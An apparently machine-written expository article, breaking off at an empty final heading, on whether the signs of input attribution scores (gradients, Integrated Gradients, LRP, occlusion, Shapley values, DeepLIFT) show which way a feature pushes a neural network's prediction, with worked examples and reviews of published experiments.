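# Whether the sign of an input attribution score shows which way a feature pushes a network's prediction

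## Signed attribution scores and the questions a sign could answer

Feature attribution methods are methods for explaining a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. They give each feature of the input (a pixel, an image patch, a word, a column of a table) a number, called an attribution score, for its part in the prediction. Most of these methods date from the 2010s, when neural networks with many layers became the main tool for classifying images and text, and people could not tell from a network's weights why it had classified a given photograph as a cat. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where the scores could show the doctor which part of the image led to the recommendation.

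Many methods produce both positive and negative scores, which software usually draws as a heatmap with red for positive and blue for negative. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, red pixels on tissue slides favour a class and blue pixels contradict it. *What is relevant in a text document?* likewise describes words as contributing for or against a decision. But "for" and "against" can mean several things, and the same feature of the same input can be positive under one meaning and negative under another.

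### The output that a score explains

A classifier's last layer computes one raw number per class, the logit. A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes might compute logits of 4, 2 and 1. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

Here the result is about 84 per cent for cat, 11 for dog and 4 for fox. A logit can be any number, while a probability lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the logits of all the classes. The sign of a feature's score can depend on which of the two is used. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a feature that weakly raises a class's logit can still get a negative score for that class's probability.

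Whoever computes the scores must therefore pick one output to explain, commonly the logit of the predicted or the correct class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts the main methods into one notation, writes this output as f(x), where x = (x₁, x₂, …) lists the feature values. Most of the methods also need a reference input x′ to measure contributions against, which many papers call the baseline. For images, it is often a black picture.

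### Where each method gets its sign

The simplest score is the plain gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to one feature:

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The derivative of a network's output with respect to a feature is positive if a small increase in the feature's value would raise the output and negative if it would lower it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) based their saliency maps on this derivative but discarded its sign. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels, because a pixel with a large derivative needs to change very little to affect the class score a lot.

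Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of a feature's value and its derivative as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. A positive product predicts a fall. The product is positive when the value and the derivative have the same sign, and it is zero when the value is zero, whatever the derivative. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows a similar effect in the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables, where two of the variables get small scores near the centre of the orbit because their values there are close to zero.

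Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the single derivative with an average. It moves the whole input in a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The sign of a score is the sign of the distance multiplied by the sign of the average slope. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the averaging with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common network operation, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0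 gives the feature a score of 1, equal to the function's full rise.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a "relevance" equal to the output itself. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and connects to neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ, and zⱼ is the total input to j including its bias (a constant that the neuron adds), the so-called epsilon rule is:

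Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

The small constant ε keeps the fraction from becoming very large when zⱼ is near zero. If a neuron's contribution has the opposite sign to the total zⱼ, its fraction is negative, and the relevance it receives has its sign reversed. A second reversal in a lower layer restores the original sign. The relevance that reaches the pixels is the net result of many such reversals.

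Occlusion involves no derivatives at all. It masks a feature, runs the network again and subtracts:

f(x) − f(x with feature i masked)

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering portions of an image and observing the classifier's output. A feature's score is positive if the output fell when the feature was covered. The sign directly measures the effect of that replacement, but someone has to choose the fill value and how many features to cover at once. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues slid grey patches of different sizes over the same photograph and got visibly different maps, which focused on the main subject only when the patches were large.

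The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model with d features, it imagines them arriving one at a time and credits each with the change in output on its arrival, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S, and the fraction with factorials is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random ordering. A feature may raise the output when some features are present and lower it when others are, and the sign of its score is the sign of the average effect. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, fill in the absent features by averaging the model's output over their possible values. For a linear model with independent features,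 the formula then reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average value, so the average serves as the reference input.

### Why gradient times input and LRP often share their signs

LRP and gradient times input look like different procedures, yet in a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, and Ancona and colleagues derived it from a more general result. The argument is short. Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation: Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true at the output neuron, where the derivative is 1. Put it into the epsilon rule with ε small enough to ignore:

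Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ

The ratio is 1 if neuron j is active, since aⱼ then equals zⱼ, and 0 if it is inactive. The ReLU's derivative has the same value in each case, so the sum equals ∂f/∂aᵢ by the chain rule, and the relevance in the lower layer is again activation times derivative. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Sarpong and Commey list the absence of biases as a condition, but the two original proofs hold without it if zⱼ includes the bias. Each bias does, however, absorb some relevance, so the scores of the features no longer add up to the output.

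Evidence about the signs of one method is therefore evidence about the other, within limits. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, has value 0.5 at zero, so the ratio of its output to its input becomes enormous when the input is close to zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule then failed to produce meaningful scores. The equivalence also does not cover the heatmaps in the tissue-slide study, which applied the epsilon rule only to the final classification layer and a different LRP rule to the convolutional layers.

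### Three questions and a linear example

Someone who sees a minus sign on a feature may want to know any of three things. The slope question is whether the output would rise if the feature's value increased slightly. The masking question is whether the output would fall if a fill value replaced the feature. The comparison question is whether the feature's actual value raised the output above the output for the reference input.

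These questions can have different answers even in a model with no hidden layers. Let f = 2a − 3b, with a = −1 and b = −2, so the output is −2 + 6 = 4. Negative inputs are not unusual. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centred images, where zero is the training average and darker-than-average pixels have negative values.

The gradients are the coefficients, +2 and −3. Gradient times input gives −1 × 2 = −2 for a and −2 × −3 = +6 for b. Masking each feature with zero confirms both scores, since the output rises from 4 to 6 without a and falls from 4 to −2 without b. Now take (−3, −3) as the reference input, where the output is −6 + 9 = 3. In a linear model, a feature's contribution relative to a reference is its coefficient times the difference in value, a definition that *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls canonical. Feature a is 2 above its reference value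 and contributes +4, while b is 1 above and contributes −3. These contributions sum to 1, the difference between the two outputs.

| Question | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Slope: does the output rise if the value goes up a little? | +2 | −3 |
| Masking: does the output fall if zero replaces the value? | −2 | +6 |
| Comparison: did the value lift the output above that of (−3, −3)? | +4 | −3 |

Every sign in the table is right for its own question. Increasing a would raise the output, but its actual value of −1 gives a lower output than zero would and a higher output than −3 would. The slopes have the same signs as the contributions in the last row only because both values lie above their reference values. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, note in a footnote that the gradient of f = wx is w for every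 x, so the gradient alone cannot give the sign of f when x can be negative. Multiplying the gradient by x gives f itself, and therefore its sign.

Completeness does not settle which sign is correct. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that divides the output among the features in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. In the example above, the terms are −2 and +6, so a would get 1 and b would get 3. These scores add up to 4, just as −2 and +6 do, but both are positive. Under this rule, every feature's score has the same sign as the prediction, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems. They therefore add a separate requirement that the sign of a feature's score match the sign of its contribution.

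In a linear model, the masking and comparison questions have the same answer whenever the fill value equals the reference value, but in a nonlinear model the answers can differ. Take f = a + b − 1.5ab, a crude model of two features that partly duplicate each other. The output is 0 when both features are 0, 1 when one is 1 and the other is 0, and 0.5 when both are 1. For the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value each give both features +0.25, because the features together raise the output by 0.5 and have identical roles. But masking either feature with a zero raises the output from 0.5 to 1, an occlusion score of −0.5, so the positive scores do not mean that the output would drop if one feature were removed.

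### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues draw a line between the slope question and the other two. Local attribution methods, in their terms, describe how the output responds to infinitesimally small changes around the actual input. Global attribution methods describe the marginal effect of a feature relative to a reference input. (The words have another common use. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, call an explanation global if it covers the whole model and local if it covers one prediction, and in that sense all the scores discussed here are local.)

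The paper's example is a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10, which an investor can use to decide where to put the next dollar. Suppose the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The global attributions, measured from zero, are then $105,000 and $10,000 (the paper misprints the second as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 requires $10,000). The second investment has by far the better rate, but the first contributed most of the total. Only the ranking differs between the local and global attributions here, because all the numbers are positive. When an input is negative, as a or b could be in f = 2a − 3b, the sign of its attribution differs too.

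On this account, multiplying the gradient by the input turns a statement about slope into one about contribution, though it can look like a trick to sharpen the heatmap. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in other terms, classing plain gradients as "output-sensitivity methods" and denying that they are attributions in the classical sense. Bach and colleagues had objected earlier that a function's derivative at a point has no direct relationship to its value there. They wanted to explain a prediction relative to the decision boundary, where the classifier is most uncertain, but the gradient may point to a nearby peak on the same side of the boundary.

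Global attribution methods calculate a feature's contribution in different ways, and they can do it badly. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion with a zero fill value equals the feature's value times its average derivative as that feature moves from zero to its actual value and the others stay fixed. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative while all the features move together. Gradient times input uses only the derivative at the actual input, as if it stayed the same all the way back to zero. In a linear model the derivative is constant, so the three methods give the same result when the reference is zero. In a nonlinear model their signs can differ, as with the duplicated features, or gradient times input can miss a contribution altogether, as it does on the flat stretch of 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

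### Three views of the sign

Researchers have interpreted the sign of an attribution score in three ways. The first view is that a positive score marks evidence and a negative score counter-evidence. This is how Bach and colleagues defined relevance, how Ancona and colleagues interpreted their Sensitivity-n experiment, and how *TRACE* (2026) reads Shapley values in models that answer questions about sounds. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls the sign of the final score "clearly meaningful". The second view, which matches the practice of Simonyan and colleagues, is that only the size of a score is worth reading, as a measure of how much the feature matters in either direction. The third, which is close to the position of Sarpong and Commey, is that a sign has a definite meaning, and so can be correct or incorrect, only for a stated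 output and a stated reference input.

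## The case that signs report evidence for and against a prediction

The people who devised the main signed attribution methods meant the signs to carry information. Bach and colleagues start from a classifier whose output is positive when a structure, such as a cat, is present and negative when it is absent. If the output is a probability, they subtract 0.5 from it. Positive relevance is evidence for the structure's presence, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

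Sundararajan and colleagues interpret the signs of Integrated Gradients in much the same way. One network they study grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions got positive scores and the interiors got negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. Another network predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of atoms with a bond between them contributed 46 per cent of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3 per cent, which leaves 57 per cent for the individual atoms. This breakdown treats the negative contribution as a deduction from the score.

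*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, a method that explains the difference between a network's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input. DeepLIFT records every neuron's activation on both inputs, then works backwards from the output to give each feature the part of the output difference due to that feature's change from its reference value. These contributions can be positive or negative, and they sum to the output difference. The paper criticises Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, because it can miss inputs that contribute negatively.

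Lundberg and Lee similarly say that red areas in their heatmaps of handwritten digits increase the probability of a class and blue areas decrease it. They also tested whether Shapley values match the way people assign credit. Participants read about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is +1, the average of its effect when it arrives first (+5) and when it arrives second (−3). People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the scores of other methods. But as with duplicate features, positive credit does not mean that removing a feature would lower the output. Curing either symptom would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5.

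### The assumption in later work

Later papers often assume the evidence reading. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses Shapley values to determine which factors work for or against a classification. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) goes further and treats a wrong sign as a defect in a method. It scores hidden neurons instead of input features, using conductance, which measures how much of the Integrated Gradients attribution flows through a neuron. Its smallest example is a network that turns x into −x and passes the result through one more unit unchanged. With a reference of 0 and an input of 1, the output is −1. Another method, which averages the gradient without multiplying it by any change in value, gives the last unit a score of +1, while conductance gives it −1, matching the output.

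The same paper compares the scores with the effect of switching off a filter (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern) in an image classifier. Across 100 images, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the resulting drop in the logit, compared with 0.49 for the rival method. Gradient times activation had a higher correlation, 0.92, though the authors warn that switching off one filter at a time favours it. The comparison for conductance covered only the ten highest-scoring filters for each image, so it provides little evidence about negative scores.

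Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025), in *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, study networks that label each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a medical scan as blood vessel or background. They treat the sign of the plain gradient as evidence, with a positive gradient pushing towards "vessel" and a negative one towards "background". This is the weakest basis for the view, because the gradient shows only how the output would change if the voxel's brightness changed slightly. A voxel with a positive gradient may still be lowering the output if it is darker than the reference. Their main finding, that the strongest positive gradients form a compact blob around the point being explained, does not depend on the evidence interpretation. It may just mean that brightening nearby voxels would raise the vessel output.

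Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) make the most testable version of this claim in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*. They state, as a general property of signed scores for image classifiers, that a negative score means removing the pixel increases the probability of the target class.

### What the mathematics guarantees

The sign of a feature's occlusion score shows, by definition, whether removing that feature lowers or raises the predicted probability, as long as the score is computed from that probability and "removing" means inserting the same fill value. This is guaranteed only when one feature is removed at a time.

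In a linear model, the sign of a score shows which way a feature pushes the prediction under nearly every attribution method, and the sign of the summed scores does the same for any group of features. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give a feature its coefficient times its value when the reference input is zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP and DeepLIFT give the same product. Setting several features to zero at once lowers the output by the sum of their scores. Removing a feature with a positive score therefore lowers the output, regardless of which other features have been removed.

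Some of this agreement also holds in nonlinear models whose features do not interact. For f = x₁² + x₂², occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give x₁² and x₂². When features interact, removing two together can change the output by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. One number per feature then cannot match both the single removals and the joint one.

Integrated Gradients still offers a guarantee about the sign in that case, because its score is the feature's change from its reference value multiplied by the average derivative along the straight line. Suppose the feature rises, and a small increase in it would not lower the output anywhere on the line. The change is then positive and the average derivative is zero or positive, so the score cannot be negative. If the feature instead falls, and moving down never lowers the output, the change is negative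 and the average derivative is zero or negative, so the score again cannot be negative. By the same argument, a feature whose movement never raises the output cannot get a positive score.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, had to add a version of this property as an axiom to repair a proof. Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed that only path methods satisfy a certain set of axioms, which includes completeness. A path method collects gradients along a route from the reference to the input, and Integrated Gradients uses a straight line. The claim relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative shares have to be allowed, and the axioms then also allow methods whose routes double back.

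Such routes can produce absurd signs. Take f = ab, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Suppose the route raises a, raises b, lowers a, lowers b, and then raises a and b again. Feature a changes the output only once, when it falls from 1 to 0 while b is 1, so its score is −1. Feature b raises the output by 1 twice, so its score is +2. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, but a's score is negative even though raising a never lowers the output when both features are between 0 and 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature +0.5.

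Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may have a negative score if the output never falls on any route along which each feature moves in one direction only. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness and two others are averages over such routes. Shapley values are also such averages when absent features take their reference values, because each order of adding features is a route that moves one feature at a time, so they share the guarantee. Sarpong and Commey caution that uniqueness results for Integrated Gradients consider only a class of methods chosen in advance, so these results do not show that the method's signs are correct in some absolute sense.

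Choi and colleagues measured whether the confidence of six image classifiers rose steadily along the path from reference to image, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for a steady rise. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, the averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. Wherever confidence falls along the path, the movement of at least one feature must be lowering it. For many images, then, these networks cannot meet the condition for all features at once, although they may meet it for some. For the other features, a positive score means only that the rises along the path outweighed the falls.

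Completeness, the requirement that scores sum to the difference between the two outputs, is the last formal support for reading signs as evidence for and against a prediction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, argue that it gives meaning to both the size and the sign of a score, since each score is the amount by which a feature contributed to an increase or a decrease between the outputs. Completeness also requires negative scores whenever the positive ones sum to more than the total change. If the output rises by 4 and the positive scores sum to 6, the remaining scores must sum to −2. A method that gives no negative scores would have to reduce the positive ones until they sum to 4.

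### Tests with a known answer

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the signs of attribution scores on artificial DNA, where they knew which patterns determined the correct output. They generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns, or motifs, that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1 motifs, a quarter only TAL1 motifs, and a quarter neither. One of the network's outputs indicated whether both kinds were present. In a sequence with both, a strong TAL1 motif is clearly evidence for that output, so giving the motif a score of zero or less is a mistake.

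Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the basic version of DeepLIFT all sometimes made this mistake. RevealCancel, a version of DeepLIFT that handles positive and negative contributions separately inside the network, did not make it. In the basic version, these contributions can cancel before they reach the input. Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input also avoided the mistake because it discards negative values, but for the same reason it gave TAL1 motifs positive scores for the output that detected only GATA1, to which those motifs were irrelevant.

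A second test used 1,000 images of handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, the researchers computed each pixel's score for class 8 minus its score for class 3, and erased pixels with a positive difference, largest first, up to a fifth of the image. If the signs are right, this should shift the network's prediction from 8 towards 3. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced the largest shifts. Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and the researchers suggest this may be because it discards negative gradients. The test supports reading the sign comparatively, as showing whether a pixel is evidence for one class over another.

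### The Sensitivity-n experiment

The broadest early test is that of Ancona and colleagues, who wanted to know whether scores predict the effect of removing several features together. They say that a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, the scores in the group sum to the change in output when zeros replace those features:

Σ Rᵢ (for i in the group) = f(x) − f(x with the group set to zero)

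Occlusion satisfies this property for n = 1 by construction. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference satisfies it when n is the total number of features, where the property is the same as completeness. Because features interact, no method can be expected to satisfy it for every n in a deep network, so the researchers measured how close each method came. For a given input and n, they drew 100 random groups of n features. They computed the sum of the scores and the change in output for each group, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. They repeated this for values of n from one to about 80 per cent of the features and averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset.

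The experiment compared gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP with the epsilon rule, basic DeepLIFT and single-feature occlusion on a range of networks:

| Data | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | A fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four different activation functions | 97.9 to 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A convolutional network | 80.5% |
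| ImageNet-type photographs | Inception V3, a large pre-trained network | 95.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | A shallow fully connected network and a recurrent network (LSTM) | 87.3% each |

On the film reviews, the shallow network behaved almost linearly. All the methods agreed, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every group size n. In the other experiments, occlusion was best for very small groups of features and got worse as the groups grew, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many features.

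Ancona and colleagues drew two conclusions about signs from these results. The first is that inputs can contain negative evidence and that attribution methods can report it correctly. Their reasons were that all the methods produce signed scores and that the correlations came close to 1 for at least some values of n. In a separate demonstration on a handwritten zero, they replaced pixels one at a time in order of score. The network's output for the correct class rose when they started with the most negative pixels.

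The correlations are weaker evidence for this reading of signs than they appear. If every group has n features, adding 3 to every score adds 3n to every group's sum and leaves the correlation unchanged. Scores of −2 and +6 would therefore give the same correlation as +1 and +9, even though one sign differs. A high correlation shows that the method has the differences between features right, but it doesn't show that zero is in the right place, and the signs depend on where zero is. Completeness partly addresses this problem for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, because it requires the scores to add up to a fixed total, which adding a constant to every score would change.

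The rise in output is more direct evidence. If masking the pixels with negative scores raises the output, those pixels were lowering it relative to the fill value. But the demonstration concerns a single digit, and the fill value matters. Pixel values ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so setting a background pixel to zero turned it mid-grey. The network had never seen digits with grey dots, and part of any change in its output could come from this unfamiliarity. Researchers have since tried to rule this out by training networks on masked images.

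The second conclusion counts against reading signs as evidence for and against a prediction in large networks, where that reading would be most useful. On Inception V3, by far the largest network in the study, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly and produced noisy heatmaps. The paper doesn't separately count correct and incorrect signs, so it is hard to know how poorly the methods did. Still, the finding means success on small networks does not automatically carry over to large ones. A heatmap of a large photograph classifier may contain real counter-evidence and still put the minus signs on the wrong pixels.

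### Methods that rule out counter-evidence

If inputs contain counter-evidence, a method that can never show it is incomplete. The clearest example is Deep Taylor Decomposition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) developed it in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* as a theoretical basis for LRP. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the neurons below it, finds a nearby point where that function is zero, and uses a first-order approximation around that point to divide the relevance among the lower neurons.

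The method requires the scores to sum to the output and none to be negative. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out negative scores requires assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. They rule them out because their output measures how much of an object is present, with zero meaning none. When there is no object, they want an empty heatmap, whereas signed scores could fill the image with positive and negative values that cancel.

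For layers whose inputs are zero or positive, the resulting rule resembles the epsilon rule of LRP but keeps only the positive weights, written w⁺:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺] · Rⱼ

A neuron with two inputs, both equal to 1, and weights of 3 and −1 outputs 2. The epsilon rule assigns the inputs scores of +3 and −1, while the Deep Taylor rule assigns them 2 and 0. Both pairs of scores sum to 2, but only the epsilon rule's negative score shows that the second input lowered the output.

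Ancona and colleagues conclude that the assumption of no negative evidence fails for their tasks. Their best evidence is that the output rose when they masked negative pixels. They left Deep Taylor Decomposition out of their comparison because of this assumption, so their study does not show that its heatmaps highlight the wrong places. Montavon and colleagues tested the method on a network that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9, and most of the relevance fell on the digit to be detected. Such a heatmap may be enough for someone who wants to know where the network detected the object, but it does not show which inputs counted against the prediction, because an input with a weight of −1 receives the same score of zero as an input that has no effect on the neuron.

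## The case for reading only the size of a score

Deep Taylor Decomposition gives no negative scores because its designers wanted a map of where the object is. Many other methods for images compute signed scores and then discard the sign, as Simonyan and colleagues did with the plain gradient. There are two main arguments for discarding it. One is that the sign of a pixel's gradient depends on the colours in the picture, not on whether the pixel shows the object. The other is that the sign changes so often between neighbouring pixels that it looks like noise.

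### Dark balls and white balls

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) make the colour argument with a network that recognises balls. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background reduces the contrast, so the ball's pixels have negative gradients for the class "ball". The pixels of a white ball on a dark background have positive gradients. Both balls are equally good evidence for the class, but a heatmap of the gradients would show the dark one in blue and the white one in red.

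They offer the argument as a possible explanation for why absolute values gave clearer pictures than signed gradients on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They make an exception for MNIST, where every digit is white on black, and say that a positive gradient there indicates a positive signal for the class.

A toy network shows how far the argument applies. Its output is the contrast |p − q|, where p is the brightness of the ball and q that of the background, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The derivatives for the ball and the background are +1 and −1 when a white ball is on black, and −1 and +1 when a black ball is on white. Gradient times input gives the white ball a score of 1 × 1 = +1 but the black ball 0 × −1 = 0. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that if black is zero, multiplying by the input can never highlight a black ball.

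If black is −1, grey 0 and white 1, the black ball scores −1 × −1 = +1, the same as the white ball. In this example, the colour argument counts against the plain gradient, but a score that measures contributions from grey gives both balls the right sign.

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, agree that a gradient's sign shows whether a pixel should be brighter or darker, and they keep the sign for that reason. They split the gradient into a positive map and a negative map. Turning a pixel black should hurt the prediction if its gradient is positive and help it if the gradient is negative, and turning it white should do the reverse.

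They tested this on six combinations of network and dataset by deleting pixels, largest gradients first, and measuring how many images kept their original predicted class as more pixels were deleted. The area under the resulting curve is lower when predictions change sooner. When black replaced the deleted pixels, the area was 0.11 to 0.37 for the positive maps and 0.23 to 0.49 for maps of absolute values. When white replaced them, it was 0.11 to 0.37 for the negative maps and 0.21 to 0.46 for maps of absolute values.

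The design favours the split maps, because a map of absolute values also selects pixels that should help the prediction when blackened. Still, the result suggests that the sign is a useful guide to the slope, even for a change as large as turning a pixel black. It does not show that a pixel with a negative gradient is evidence against the prediction. The dark ball would pass the same test, since whitening it would hurt the prediction.

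### Signs that alternate between neighbouring pixels

Plain gradients of photograph classifiers look speckled, with large and small values scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply at small scales. They took one image, changed it too slightly for a person to notice, and plotted one pixel's derivatives along the way. The derivatives changed considerably, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly.

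Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the gradient map. The average is signed, so a pixel whose gradient is positive on half the copies and negative on the other half ends up near zero. Judged by eye, the maps were best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

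In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) offer a theoretical reason for such fluctuations. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

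The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every neuron on it is active. Suppose half the neurons in each layer are active for any given input, and half of those are also active for a second input. A path that crosses L layers and is active for the first input is then active for the second with probability 1/2^L. Because the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L. For ten layers, that is about 0.001, and the two gradients agree in sign about half the time.

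Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Correlation falls more slowly in these networks. It falls as (3/4)^L in the simplest version and roughly as 1/√L with batch normalisation, a common rescaling step.

This result only partly explains the speckle. It concerns the gradients for two different inputs, not for two neighbouring pixels of one image. It also applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect.

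Downsampling layers, which shrink the image as it passes through a network, offer a more direct explanation of why neighbouring pixels get different scores. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 × 16 image whose pixels all equal 1. A convolution slides a 2 × 2 grid of weights (1, 1, 1 and −1) over the image, moving two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Each pixel meets exactly one weight, so its gradient for the summed output is that weight. A quarter of the pixels get −1 and the rest get +1, in a regular pattern, although the image is uniform.

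An even sparser pattern occurs in ResNet34 and ResNet50, two common residual networks. According to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023), these networks contain convolutions with a single weight per channel and a stride of 2. Such a layer uses only a quarter of its input positions, so the other three quarters receive no gradient from it.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) looked for these patterns in full-sized networks and found a checkerboard in the gradients of a ResNet50 at its max-pooling layers. These layers keep only the largest value in each small window, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position and zero to its neighbours. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same increase in fine-grained variation, so the cause is the architecture rather than training. The increase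 was much smaller with average-pooling, which shares the gradient evenly.

They then filtered the fine-grained variation out of the gradient. The filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the original did, so they concluded that the variation carries no useful information. They also tested attribution methods with a score that is higher when the predicted probability rises quickly as the top pixels are inserted and falls quickly as they are deleted. On 1,280 photographs, filtering raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28, Integrated Gradients' from 0.24 to 0.31 and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37. VarGrad and SquareGrad, which discard the sign, scored 0.36 without filtering, and filtering did not improve their scores.

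These numbers support reading only the size of a score, but filtering may be an alternative. SmoothGrad, which averages signed gradients, did as well after filtering as the unsigned methods. Much of the benefit of dropping the sign may therefore come from stopping fine-grained noise from cancelling the signal, which a filter can also do.

"Noise" may also not be the right word. In the convolution with a stride of 2, the negative slopes are correct, because brightening one of those pixels does lower the output, but they don't reflect anything in the picture. Noisy gradients would fit Ancona and colleagues' finding that gradient-based methods predicted signs poorly on Inception V3. However, some researchers believe that alternating signs are real effects of the pixels, and tests with masked training can examine this.

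### How methods discard the sign

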